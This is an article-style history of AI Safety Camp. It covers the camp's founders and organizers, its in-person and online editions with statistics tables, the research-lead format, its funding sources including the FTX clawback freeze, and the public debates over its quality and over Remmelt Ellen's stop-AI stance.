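# AI Safety Camp: its founders, organizers, funding and Remmelt Ellen's turn to stopping AI development

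## How the camp was founded and first run in person, 2017 to 2019

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a nonprofit program in which small teams, made up mostly of newcomers, carry out a research project in AI safety. AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Volunteers ran the first camp in April 2018 on Gran Canaria, and the tenth edition took place online in 2025. The *AI Safety Camp* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety community publishes, describes a program for "diversely skilled researchers" who want to try working together on an open problem. Much of the camp's early network and money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available.

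Linsefors, the camp's initiator, later recalled that when she began studying AI safety in 2017, three organizations already had public reading guides: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the careers advisers 80,000 Hours. Getting from reading to research was harder. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still called the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) an "emerging field", and few experienced people had time to train anyone. Existing programs required a large commitment or left little time for research. MIRI's *Applications are open for MSFP* (2019) offered summer fellows free food and lodging in Bodega Bay, California, but required them to stay on site for the whole program, with no major appointments elsewhere. A summer school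 in Prague in August 2018 had lectures and little time for independent work.

### Five organizers

Linda Linsefors had a PhD in theoretical physics from Université Grenoble Alpes, on loop quantum gravity, and had studied AI and AI safety online for about a year while working at a lab in Umeå, Sweden, on tools for analysing information flow in networks. She wanted people to work with. Ellen and Linsefors recount in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018) that she went to the Effective Altruism Global conference in London in November 2017 to look for a "multiplayer solution" that would also help others who were stuck in the same way. After many corridor conversations, she had a vague plan to rent a venue, invite people and try to do research together.

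Tom McGrath overheard Linsefors talking about the camp during an open office hour of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety work. He was a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College London who built statistical models of animal behaviour, and he was about to start an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He became responsible for preparing the teams. Remmelt Ellen met Linsefors while she was couchsurfing at a mutual contact's home. He was operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, which he says he co-founded, and he oversaw planning for RAISE, an online AI safety course. Ellen took on meetings and logistics, and he and Linsefors set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest.

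Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson also found the group in time to join the first organizers' call. Schoots, who took on the interviews and the program, had a research master's in pure mathematics from Leiden and worked as a data scientist in the Netherlands. Kristoffersson had managed a project of 30 software engineers at Ericsson and had since contracted for the Future of Humanity Institute. The others called him their "international connector". The core team was complete within a week. Ellen and Linsefors attributed the team's speed to self-selection, since each member had taken the initiative to get in touch, and to a habit of deciding on the spot what to do next and who would do it.

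People have since called Ellen "the founder", but he rejects the title. In an online argument about the camp's funding some years later, he described himself as "at best a co-founder" and credited Linsefors with initiating the first camp. According to the 2018 account, she had the idea before she met any of the others, so it is fair to call her the initiator and the five of them co-founders. Linsefors dates the program to 2017, when planning began, although nobody attended a camp until the following spring.

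### The plan and what became of it

In February 2018 the organizers published a proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, for a small test in April and a full camp in July or August, probably at the EA Hotel, a co-working hub that Greg Colbourn was planning in the UK. They had originally meant to hold the first camp in July, in Berlin or the UK. Maia Pasek, who was from a group called Crow's Nest and is also listed in the proposal as an organizer, then suggested Las Palmas as an alternative. The organizers decided to test the format there on a small scale, reasoning that the island was cheap and that people there could arrange a venue.

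About 20 participants would work in teams of three to five. They would propose the projects, and experienced researchers would help refine them in one or two sessions of several hours, then comment on drafts at the end. In between, each participant would work five to ten hours a week online. The organizers hoped this would make efficient use of scarce expert time and let people who were unsure about research try it without committing to a PhD. They acknowledged that projects had to be short, close to published work and easy to divide among several people, which would favour small extensions of existing results over new approaches. They accepted this because they also wanted to produce researchers who would take bigger risks later.

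Thirty-two people applied for the test, and the organizers considered most of them strong candidates, but the apartment they had booked slept only twelve. They took over a whole hostel and ran the full edition in April instead of July, which left them three months less to plan it.

The organizers invited every applicant to an interview call. Those who got through listed the topics they wanted to work on and, over a series of calls, were sorted into five teams around the most popular topics. The teams then had roughly six weeks to prepare online. Some divided up a reading list, while others wrote a research proposal and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans.

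The ten days in Las Palmas were mostly co-working, with no teachers. The organizers wanted participants who already thought AI risk mattered, and did not try to persuade anyone of it. Teams presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the tenth, and had a half day and a full day off so that they could work hard without burning out. On days five and six the organizers scheduled support sessions, including "Hamming circles", in which a small group helps each member with the problem that most holds them back. A few participants found these surprisingly useful, but they took up daylight hours that teams wanted for research, so the organizers recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening. Two mentors from Center for Applied Rationality workshops, Ben Sancetta and Anne Wissemann, were there to help with personal or team problems and had little to do.

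Ellen and Linsefors reported 32 applicants and 25 acceptances, and said four of the 25 could not come. But a statistics file that AI Safety Camp kept later lists 31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 people at the camp.

That file also lists a cost of €11,572, or about €579 for each of the 20 participants for ten days, including the hostel. The figure is low partly because the organizers were volunteers who weren't paid for months of evening calls. It also leaves out some items they bought with their own money. A handful of donors covered the cost, and the €2,133 left over went towards the next camp.

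### What went wrong, and what came out

Most of the problems Ellen and Linsefors described stemmed from the lost three months. The organizers rushed out documents and did not compare enough venues. They accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left those people unsure of their place. This happened because the organizers had not decided whether to choose people first and build teams around them, or to fix the topics and teams first and then admit people who fit. They tried to do everything at once. One team of five found its topic too small and split in two, after which the organizers advised a limit of four.

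Getting help from advisors was a separate problem, which more time would only partly have solved. Senior researchers answered email slowly, so if the organizers waited until the teams had topics, replies might come too late to be useful. Writing earlier risked bothering specialists in subjects that no team would choose. The teams ended up having to chase the advisors themselves. By the end of the camp, most of the organizers were exhausted and unwilling to lead another one soon.

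Participants gave the same weak spots lower ratings. The 20 who filled in the form rated the camp as a whole 4.75 out of five and the ten days of research 4.5, but team formation only 3.39 and the preparation phase 3.59.

The organizers had set two targets: at least three draft papers that the research community found promising, and at least three participants getting funding or a research job within a year. They declared the second target met in less than a month, after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded the team working on bounded rationality. That target was easy to meet, since one grant to one team was enough. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds beforehand, so the camp deserves little credit for their later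 careers.

AI Safety Camp lists one paper from Gran Canaria among its research outputs, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by James Bell, Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse. It deals with agents that learn by trial and error in settings where the outcome depends on how others predict they will behave. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it for a spotlight presentation in 2021, more than three years after the team began. McGrath was on another team, which wrote software to test whether an agent avoids unwanted side effects in a simple grid-shaped world.

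### Prague and Madrid

With the founders worn out, some participants took over. One of them, Jessica Cooper, McGrath's teammate on the side-effects project, organized the second camp with Johannes Heidecke, Jan Kulveit, Jiří Nadvorník, Kristina Nemcova and Wissemann, in collaboration with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Ellen stepped back to an advising role. The camp took place at Loutí, in the countryside near Prague. The announcement, *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, described almost the same format as before, with seven weeks of online preparation followed by ten days together.

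The third camp was held in Madrid in spring 2019, although the founders had tentatively planned to use the EA Hotel in Blackpool. Ellen was an organizer again, alongside Heidecke, Nemcova, Sabrina Kavanagh, David Lindner, Fabian Steuer, Brandon Perry and Tomáš Gavenčiak. Lindner, Steuer, Perry and Gavenčiak had been on research teams in Prague. Seven of the people accepted for Madrid were both organizers and participants, so by then the camp was recruiting its staff largely from its own alumni.

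The figures below come from the statistics file of AI Safety Camp; ratings are averages out of five.

| | Gran Canaria | Prague | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12–22 April 2018 | 4–14 October 2018 | 26 April–5 May 2019 |
| Applicants | 31 | 57 | 69 |
| Accepted | 27 | 37 | 40 |
| Attended | 20 | 27 | 28 |
| Teams | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Cost | €11,572 | €14,762 | about €20,986 |
| Cost per participant | €579 | €547 | €750 |
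| Preparation phase | 3.59 | 3.33 | 3.85 |
| Team formation | 3.39 | 3.95 | 4.27 |
| Research sprint | 4.5 | 4.48 | 4.23 |
| Camp as a whole | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.46 |

Applications more than doubled in a year, while attendance rose by eight people. At each camp, at least a quarter of the people accepted did not come, which hurts a program built on teams of three to five. In feedback forms that AI Safety Camp collected from 21 people in Prague, one participant described trouble getting a team to work after one member failed to arrive and another lost interest in the topic. Others wanted regular check-ins or small compulsory deliverables during the online weeks. The most pointed suggestion was to make every proposal state a research question before anyone joined a team, because many topics only described an interesting area and left people guessing what the group meant to achieve. Participants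 also wrote fondly of the ten days together, which several likened to a hackathon, though one warned that a team would leave with "presentable, but not publishable results".

That was about right, since the output list has four papers from the 24 teams of these three editions, though it depends on people remembering to add their work. The four are the NeurIPS paper, a journal article by Perry and Risto Uuk on AI governance and policymaking that began in Prague, and one workshop paper each from Prague and Madrid. The rest of the list is blog posts and software. The compilers were careful about claiming credit, and noted that a well-developed post by Kulveit on how human values work probably owed little to the camp because he had been busy with other things during the retreat.

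Madrid is the hardest of the three to judge. Its ratings for preparation and team formation were the best so far, so the organizers had apparently made progress on the founders' two main complaints, yet the overall rating fell by 0.3. With 20 to 25 forms per edition, a few unhappy participants could account for that drop. But more advanced participants were also divided in conversation, and one experienced researcher and organizer concluded that the camp was "on the edge of fundable". In a note beside that verdict, the camp wrote that Madrid was probably its least well-organized edition.

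Linsefors had gone back to research and to running her own events. CHAI (2018) listed her among the MIRI participants at a workshop for research interns in August 2018. A year later she was running learning-by-doing workshops at the EA Hotel; AI Safety Support's *Past Events* lists two of them. She returned as an organizer for the eighth camp, in 2023. Ellen is the only one of the five named in the records of all ten editions up to 2025. He now describes himself as coordinator of the camp's Stop/Pause area, for projects that aim to halt or restrict AI development.

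A new group of organizers chose Toronto for the fourth edition. Their call for applications, *Application deadline EXTENDED to January 19th for AI Safety Camp*, offered free room and board in early May 2020, but by May the camp had moved online.

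## How later organizers moved the camp online and handed projects to research leads

Seven organizers, among them JJ Hepburn and Nix Goldowsky-Dill, had raised about $40,000 for a ten-day camp in Toronto. The pandemic made travel impossible, so they kept the May 2020 dates and held the fourth edition (AISC4) in video rooms. According to AI Safety Camp's statistics file, 24 people took part and the camp cost $11,162. The organizers carried the remaining $28,852 over to the next year, when it covered all of AISC5 and left about $18,660.

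Participants were less happy than they had been in Madrid. The 19 who returned a form gave AISC4 an average of 3.83 out of five and their own productivity 3.33. The organizers also noted feedback from four of the more advanced participants. Two were very happy with their teams, and two guessed that the camp had been a better use of their time than the alternatives. The notes are unclear about the other two on each point.

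AISC4 had kept the earlier format of a preparation phase and a ten-day sprint. AISC5 instead ran from late January to the end of May 2021, and satisfaction rose to 4.16. One of its 12 teams wrote *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, about trained agents that remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. According to AI Safety Camp's list of outputs, ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper. Its acceptance showed that a team working entirely online could produce serious research.

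By then the organizers had other reasons to stay online. In its December 2023 funding case, AI Safety Camp cited savings on venues and travel, flexible hours, and the chance to reach people outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where most AI safety organizations are. A participant from the 2022 edition, commenting on the January 2024 fundraising post *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, wrote that an online, part-time program asks for much less commitment, which suits people who are still finding out whether the work is for them.

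The table is based on the statistics file, except for the last row, which is based on a later AI Safety Camp fundraising page. From AISC8 on, the table gives a separate count of the people who led projects.

| Edition | Dates | Format | Organizers | Participants | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online | Cynthia Yoon, Nix Goldowsky-Dill, Sebastian Kosch, JJ Hepburn, Andrew Player, Colin Bested, Remmelt Ellen | 24 | 6 |
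| AISC5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | Ellen, Rebecca Baron, Richard Möhn, Max Chiswick, Goldowsky-Dill | 22 | 12 |
| AISC6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | Online | Ellen, Kristi Uustalu, Adam Shimi, Sai Joseph | 45 | 13 |
| AISC7 | 9–18 October 2022 | In person, near Prague | Uustalu, Ellen | 11 | 3 |
| AISC8 | 4 January–18 June 2023 | Online | Linda Linsefors, Uustalu, Ellen | 65, plus 14 leads | 16 |
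| AISC9 | 13 January–25 April 2024 | Online | Linsefors, Ellen | 122, plus 24 leads | 29 |
| AISC10 | 11 January–20 April 2025 | Online | Linsefors, Ellen, Robert Kralisch | 156, plus 31 leads | 31 |
| AISC11 | January–April 2026 | Online | Kralisch, Ellen | – | about 29 |

The camp kept finding organizers among its alumni. Kosch had been on a research team in Madrid. Chiswick and Shimi were both on AISC4 teams before they helped run AISC5 and AISC6. Shimi's team studied what it means for an AI system to be directed at a goal, and he continued that research with two teammates after the camp. Kralisch joined an AISC8 team working on AI architectures that are easier to interpret, and became an organizer two editions later. Joseph, by contrast, organized AISC6 before working on an AISC9 project about automating alignment research.

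Applications rose from 39 for AISC5 to 229 for AISC6. Both camps were online, so the format alone can't explain the increase. One difference was that AISC6 had mentors who chose the topics. For example, Beth Barnes mentored Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe on a survey paper that a NeurIPS workshop later accepted.

After the camp moved online, only AISC7, in October 2022, met in person. Uustalu and Ellen invited 12 people to Loutí, where the second camp had taken place. Eleven came and one worked remotely. It was more like a retreat for people already at work than a camp for newcomers. One of the projects was Forrest Landry's argument that AGI cannot be made safe, which Ellen later promoted. The organizers put the cost at roughly $2,000 per participant, more than double the figure for Madrid, not counting stipends they had promised but did not pay. They sent out no feedback form, so there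 are no ratings to compare with those of the other editions.

### How the research-lead format works

The founders had left open whether to start with people or with projects. Since AISC8, the camp has started with projects. A research lead (renamed "project lead" for AISC11) proposes a project, picks a team from the applicants and works on it with them. AI Safety Camp said in a funding appeal that its organizers had arrived at this format after several rounds of participant feedback.

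Linsefors wrote in an April 2024 notice that the organizers plan the camp each August and open applications for research leads in September. In the September 2025 call, one year of a PhD, a completed AI safety program or an internship with an AI safety organization was enough experience to lead a project, and the organizers would consider other research experience. For projects to stop harmful AI development, they wanted a lead who had overseen that kind of work or had a solid plan to recruit teammates who had. Leads could use someone else's idea if they understood it and cited the source.

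Applicants revise their plans in October. Each draft gets comments from the organizer whose ideas are closest to it, and sometimes from former leads and a few other trusted people. Everyone who applied on time gets at least one call. The organizers judge the revised plan, so an applicant can still be accepted after a weak first draft. In the January 2024 comments, Linsefors said that in the projects she oversaw, she looked for a reasonable plan, no large risk of harm, and a theory of change, meaning an account of how the project could reduce the risk from AI. She was strict only about the theory of change, which she discussed with every lead in her area. The organizers admitted 14 of 22 applicants for AISC8, 24 of 40 for AISC9 and 31 of 51 for AISC10, or about six in ten each time.

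In November the organizers publish the accepted plans and invite people to apply to the projects. The leads read the applications, hold the interviews and choose their teams by the end of December. This saves a lot of work for the organizers, who in 2018 had themselves offered every applicant an interview. For AISC10, 418 people applied to join a team. The file lists 258 interviews and 173 invitations, and 156 people started.

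The teams then work part-time from mid-January to April. The AISC9 schedule began with a weekend of first team meetings and one-on-one chats, continued with weekly team meetings, and ended with four days of presentations. Besides the lead, each team had a coordinator to keep its meetings and tasks on track. Members had to work at least five hours a week. Leads of AISC11 projects had to work at least ten, and no one could propose a project and leave others to do it.

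Because research leads did the recruiting, the camp could grow quickly with very few staff. The first eight editions had 251 participants in total. Linsefors counted 159 at AISC9, somewhat more than the file lists, and only she and Ellen ran that edition. Four of the leads at AISC8 and at least nine at AISC10 were former participants.

### Can inexperienced people lead inexperienced teams?

Linsefors's main argument for the format is that experienced mentors are scarce. MATS, a selective, full-time program, pairs its participants with well-known researchers, and she recommended it to anyone who could get in. But she thought there were dozens more people able to guide a project and hundreds worth guiding. The camp finds some of them by offering leads help with their projects in exchange for their time and a plan. She also distrusted selection from the top, arguing that the solution to alignment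 may well be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people will only find it if they can follow their own ideas.

One drawback is that a lead may know little more than the team. Linsefors raised this problem herself when replying to a critic who doubted the camp's quality, and called it "not a trivial question". She argued that a research lead's job is to propose a project, plan it and see it through, which is much easier than advising someone on research in general. Leads may offer mentorship, but it isn't their job. The organizers require a written plan and help with it where necessary. They also require leads to take an active part, and Linsefors thought the extra hours largely made up for the missing experience. Applicants can read the plan and decide whether the project is worth their time. She acknowledged that one participant in the previous edition had regretted joining because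 they could have learned more elsewhere.

This is a reasonable defence, but much of it depends on the organizers' feedback in October, which Linsefors described as very staff-intensive and the biggest bottleneck in the system. So the camp can add teams easily, but checking whether a project makes sense still takes hours of an organizer's time. Linsefors conceded that with more staff, the organizers could do more to help leads improve their projects.

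The ratings are inconclusive. When the format was introduced at AISC8, participants' likelihood of recommending the camp to a friend fell from 8.68 to 7.56 out of ten, then recovered to 8.30 at AISC9. Five AISC9 projects were cancelled, though apparently 108 of the 122 team members stayed to the end. One AISC6 participant looked briefly at the AISC9 projects and was surprised to find them no worse, on average, than those the established mentors had proposed two years earlier. The score for the most relevant question on the form, about mentors and getting feedback, had risen to 4.11 at AISC6, but the file has no score for it from AISC8 onwards.

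### Online and in-person editions compared

Everyone who rated the 2018 and 2019 camps had spent most of two weeks with the other participants. Those camps cost €547 to €750 per participant and received average overall ratings of 4.46 to 4.76 out of five. These are the corresponding figures for the online editions up to AISC9, with ratings also averaged out of five and leads included in the number of people.

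| | AISC4 | AISC5 | AISC6 | AISC8 | AISC9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $465 | $463 | $67 | $383 | $770 |
| Satisfaction with the camp | 3.83 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.05 |
| Likely to ask a teammate for help | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.21 | 4.06 | 4.11 |
| Likely to ask someone outside the team | 3.28 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Forms returned | 19 | 19 | 19 | 34 | 44 |
| People taking part | 24 | 22 | 45 | 79 | 146 |

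Every online edition scored lower than all three early camps. Participants remained willing to turn to their own teammates, but their willingness to contact anyone else fell steadily. This may be because each lead recruits a separate team and the teams meet separately. Newcomers to the field may lose out, because people they meet over dinner from other teams can later become collaborators.

Even so, the gap is not a measured effect of going online, because the forms changed along with the format.

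In 2018 and 2019 the organizers asked participants how they felt about the camp, and from AISC4 on they asked how satisfied they were. All 20 participants on Gran Canaria filled in the form, but fewer than a third did at AISC9, and the people who reply may well be the ones who enjoyed the camp most or least. The organizers first asked about contact with people on other teams at AISC4, so no in-person camp has a score for it. That score has since declined entirely among online editions, while the camp grew to six times its size, and people in a larger group know a smaller share of the others. The closest question asked in both formats was how happy people were with the socializing, which scored 3.31 in Madrid and 3.39 at AISC4.

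The costs are even harder to compare. The early figures are in euros and include housing, while the AISC6 figure covers operations only. At AISC9, $93,600 of the recorded spending went on stipends and $160 on running the camp, and the per-person figure seems to leave out the research leads. None of the AISC8 or AISC9 figures include the organizers' pay. The figures do indicate that an online camp costs almost nothing to host, so the money can go to paying people instead of housing and feeding them.

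### After Linsefors

In December 2024, shortly before AISC10, AI Safety Camp announced that Linsefors would take a break from organizing and stay on as an advisor. She kept organizing until that edition ended. At the time of the AISC11 fundraiser, the organizers wrote that she had returned to research, and they were still looking for someone like her.

Kralisch and Ellen ran AISC11 together. Kralisch, who has a background in cognitive science and describes himself on his LessWrong profile as an independent alignment researcher, handled conceptual and technical research. He gave feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19. Ellen ran the separate area for stopping or pausing AI development, which doubled to ten projects. A year earlier, they had expected to manage only 25 projects without a third organizer. AI Safety Camp's November 2025 project list included a channel for short videos about losing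 control of AI, a model of possible routes to a treaty pausing AI development, and a study of how AI agents collude in market games.

Both were again the contacts in March 2026, when AI Safety Camp began raising money for AISC12. They hoped to hire another organizer if donations went well beyond the basic budget. They also planned to examine the assumptions behind each research proposal more rigorously during the application process, the step on which Linsefors's defence of the format depends. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory of training programs, listed team applications for the camp as open from 13 to 29 November. If AISC12 follows the usual calendar, its leads are choosing their teams in December 2026 and will start work with them in January.

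## How the camp was paid for, and why some funders refused

A few donors paid for the first camp. From 2019 to 2021 the camp's main funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds. Its managers published reasons for their grants, so their early doubts about the camp are public.

Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also worked on LessWrong, wrote up all four grants. In *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) he explained why the fund was giving $25,000 for the Madrid camp. Participants had given him mostly positive feedback, and people in Europe had few other chances to work on alignment. But he didn't know any of the organizers well and wasn't sure he had seen significant results. Reviews of past camps suggested that personal conflict had affected many participants, and he thought the grant was most likely to do harm through a serious conflict. Nicole Ross of the Centre for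 Effective Altruism, who had considered funding the camp from a different program, worried that very talented people might find the other participants weak and form a low opinion of the field.

Five months later the fund gave another $41,000. In *August 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) Habryka called this the grant he was most uncertain about, mainly because he had little evidence of how the last two camps had gone. His biggest concern about the camps was that participants got too little feedback and mentorship. Everyone in Prague had produced a write-up or some code, but as far as he could see no alignment researcher had commented on any of it. After approving the money, he found out that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event with some of the same organizers. He wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more closely. Yet in November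 Habryka (2019) reported a $29,000 grant for Toronto, explaining only briefly that he had contacted more past participants and that their answers were on the whole quite positive.

The fund looked more closely in 2021, when it gave $85,000. Habryka surveyed some alumni and talked to others who had since done promising work. According to *May 2021* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021), he still thought mentorship had barely improved. But some alumni reported very large benefits, none reported substantial harm, and everyone he reached thought the camp had been, at worst, a slightly less valuable use of their time than the alternative. He also saw few similar events, so a refusal would have left newcomers with even fewer options. That last argument no longer applied when the camp ran out of money, because by then there were several competing programs.

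The four grants add up to $180,000, which matches the total for EA Funds on the EA Forum's topic page about the camp. The table lists the income for which there is a figure. The first figures come from funders' pages and that topic page, and the later ones, for 2024, come from the organizers.

| When | From | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | LTFF | $25,000 | Madrid camp |
| August 2019 | LTFF | $41,000 | A renamed "AI Safety Research Program" |
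| November 2019 | LTFF | $29,000 | Toronto camp |
| April 2021 | LTFF | $85,000 | A virtual and a physical camp |
| Second half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $130,000 | General support |
| By July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $290,000 | Not specified |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | $65,500 | AISC10 |
| 2024 | Other private donors | $7,500 | Not specified |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants | $30,000 | Not specified |
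| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $90,000, plus up to $110,000 in matching | General support |

The list is incomplete, since Ellen also recalled receiving $35,000 in 2021 from a funder he called SFP. The LTFF counted Toronto as the fifth camp, but AI Safety Camp counts it as the fourth, so the $41,000 may not have gone to a numbered edition.

### The FTX money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $130,000 from Tallinn for the camp. The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then gave $290,000, more than the LTFF had given in all four of its grants.

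FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. A bankruptcy estate can demand the return of money paid out before the collapse (a clawback), and a charity that has already spent its grant may have to find the money elsewhere. AI Safety Camp wrote in its appeal for AISC10 that it had frozen $255,000 to cover possible claims. In June 2023 it also froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run AISC9 as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was earmarked for stipends, so AISC9 could pay participants but not organizers.

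All of this comes from the organizers, who did not say in their later appeals what happened to the frozen money. A year later they estimated their surplus from past camps at $21,000, so they evidently could not spend the $255,000.

Bergal (*April 2023*, 2023) explained on behalf of the LTFF that the fund had raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less funding was available for work on the long-term future. Applications to the fund had also risen, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The camp therefore had to replace its largest grant while many more applicants were competing for less money.

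### Asking the public

The organizers turned to Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money publicly and donors can explain their decisions. For AISC10 they published two example budgets. The cheaper one totaled $58,000, with $56,000 to pay two organizers $7,000 a month each for four months and $2,000 for software. It included no stipends and no support for teams once their projects were under way. The normal budget totaled $313,000, with $126,000 for three organizers for six months, the same $2,000 for software, and $185,000 for stipends. Stipends made up 59% of the normal budget, and the organizers could drop them without cancelling the camp.

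They got something close to the cheaper version. Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks at their request, and donors there gave $65,500. SFF made no main grant, but its speculation grantors, who can each recommend smaller sums, gave $30,000. AI Safety Camp reported getting two pieces of feedback from SFF, one of them enthusiastic. The other was a general explanation that about 100 projects had swamped the fund and that money had become tighter since Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, which overlaps with EA and AI safety. AISC10 paid stipends only to participants in low-income countries.

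For AISC11, the organizers told donors what each sum would buy. With $15,000, they would facilitate ten projects without running a full camp. With $40,000, they could host 25 projects, and that sum plus the $21,000 surplus would pay Ellen and Kralisch $30,500 each for the whole edition. Adding a third organizer would raise the target to $70,000, and stipends for 40 projects would raise it to $300,000. They also argued that keeping a program going costs less than rebuilding it after its organizers have found other jobs.

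SFF funded the camp again in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records $90,000 outright and a matching pledge of up to $110,000, with Tallinn as the source. In its appeal for AISC12, AI Safety Camp told donors that SFF would match each dollar until 31 March 2026 and that up to $90,000 of the matching money was left. If this was the same pledge, earlier donations had used about $20,000 of it. The basic budget had grown to $126,000, more than twice the cheaper version from two years before. The LTFF, which once described itself as the camp's "most central and reliable funder", is closing. EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund that will also consider field-building.

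Ellen thinks uncertain funding made the camp worse. On the AISC11 page he called AISC3 and AISC4 the lowest-quality editions. He wrote that he was burned out during AISC3, in Madrid, that COVID forced AISC4 online at short notice, and that both ran on very little money. The accounts support only part of this. AISC3 cost more per participant than either earlier camp, and AISC4 left most of its budget unspent, so more money would probably not have made AISC4 much better. Ellen also argues more generally that organizers can't commit to a program or plan ahead without knowing whether they will be paid, which fits 2023 much better.

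### The refusals

For AISC9 and what came after, the organizers approached an evaluator who had assessed the camp for both SFF and the LTFF in an earlier round. They said he was too busy to do it again, and probably not very interested in most of the projects they had found leads for or in the area then called "do not build uncontrollable AI". The organizers also blamed themselves for spending little time on networking and on explaining their views to funders.

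Ellen said that the camp sent Open Philanthropy a short application in early 2023 to replace the FTX money, but the funder declined. He knew of at least one other organization it had turned down in the same way. The camp had not otherwise applied, because he saw no grant program that fit: Open Philanthropy supported university courses, people making early career decisions, and programs that selected "highly talented" young people. He had also heard that another organization had to choose research topics the funder's staff liked, which neither he nor Linsefors was willing to do.

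Ellen added that he had not helped matters by criticizing Open Philanthropy online for supporting companies that build AGI. He stood by what he had said but regretted how confrontational he had been, since people could associate anything he wrote with the camp. This is only Ellen's account, and it doesn't establish that his criticism lost the camp any funding. When he gave it, Linsefors was preparing a new application to Open Philanthropy.

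Some of the same funders did pay for work that began at the camp. The AISC8 project on policy proposals for high-risk AI later received $200,000 from Open Philanthropy and $184,000 from SFF, and became the AI Standards Lab. A funder could reasonably prefer to wait and back the projects that succeed, but someone still has to fund the early work before anyone knows which projects will.

### Is the camp still good?

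In January 2024, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa made the fullest public argument against funding the camp, in the comments on the fundraising post for AISC10. Colleagues had told him that the camp used to be good, but he saw no particular reason to believe it still was, and he thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. He thought MATS and similar programs now attracted the best people and made better use of mentors. The camp's list of papers was short and included few recent ones. He also asked whether Ellen could tell good research from crankery, citing harsh reactions to posts Ellen had shared about Forrest Landry's argument that AGI cannot be made safe.

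Linsefors conceded that the camp's participants were on average less talented than those at MATS, because the camp deliberately set a lower bar to reach people whom selective programs miss. Some of its participants later got into MATS, which she took as evidence that MATS doesn't recognize everyone's talent at first. Some people also can't leave a job or a degree for a full-time program. On the camp's papers, she replied that most of its value lay in what people learned, and suggested counting what alumni published afterwards. Lucius Bushnaq, an AISC6 participant who now works at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, noted that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so it was weak evidence of a decline.

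The question about Ellen's judgement is harder to settle. He acknowledged that some of the posts had been too unpolished to share and had caused unnecessary friction, but objected that Kwa was relying on other people's reactions instead of examining the argument. Ellen also relied on other people's opinions when he pointed out that SFF had given Landry $170,000 and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had discussed the argument with Landry for six hours. Bushnaq replied that Ellen had been posting "cranky technical stuff" during AISC6 too, and that the program had still been fantastic. Ellen said he was glad Kwa had raised the matter because it gave the organizers a chance to respond.

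In January 2025 Habryka, who had recommended all four LTFF grants, named Ellen as his main reason for no longer supporting the camp. Others in the Manifund discussion understood him to think that the camp's quality had dropped and that few of its projects were good. Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, and that Habryka had stopped giving the camp money at the same time as funding fell across the field. She guessed that the research-lead format had led him to judge the camp more by its projects. The camp accepted every project that met a minimum standard, so she expected anyone reading the list to dislike most of the projects, and readers to disagree about which ones were good.

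Habryka's concern about mentorship dates from 2019, and the camp's later format is designed to work without established mentors, so he had reasons for doubt apart from Ellen. Ellen and Linsefors chose projects independently, and most were in Linsefors's area, which Kralisch has since taken over. The organizers also offered to earmark donations for whatever a donor preferred. But Ellen is one of only two people running the camp, so a donor who distrusts his judgement can't avoid him entirely.

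Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave a small donation to the AISC11 fundraiser and explained why he wasn't giving more. He did not know the organizers or many participants, and he didn't understand why other donors weren't keener. He disliked the polarization he associated with stopping or pausing AI, and said that if he had to choose a side he might favour AGI sooner. He also wondered whether organizers were leaving because the camp lacked money, and whether funders were holding back because it lacked organizers. Linsefors answered that nothing was wrong with the camp and that she was leaving because she was tired of organizing it, as she usually is after running the same event a few times. Ellen pointed out that the camp's other projects outnumbered its Stop/Pause projects by about five to one, and argued that slowing AI development would give alignment researchers more time.

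Chris Leong, who took part in the camp in 2020 and later led a project, donated to it and credited it with sharpening his research direction. But he thought newcomers needed more help judging which projects mattered, and that the organizers should insist on a strong theory of impact. Linsefors replied that they already required a theory of impact that made sense.

### What alumni careers and Arb's evaluation can show

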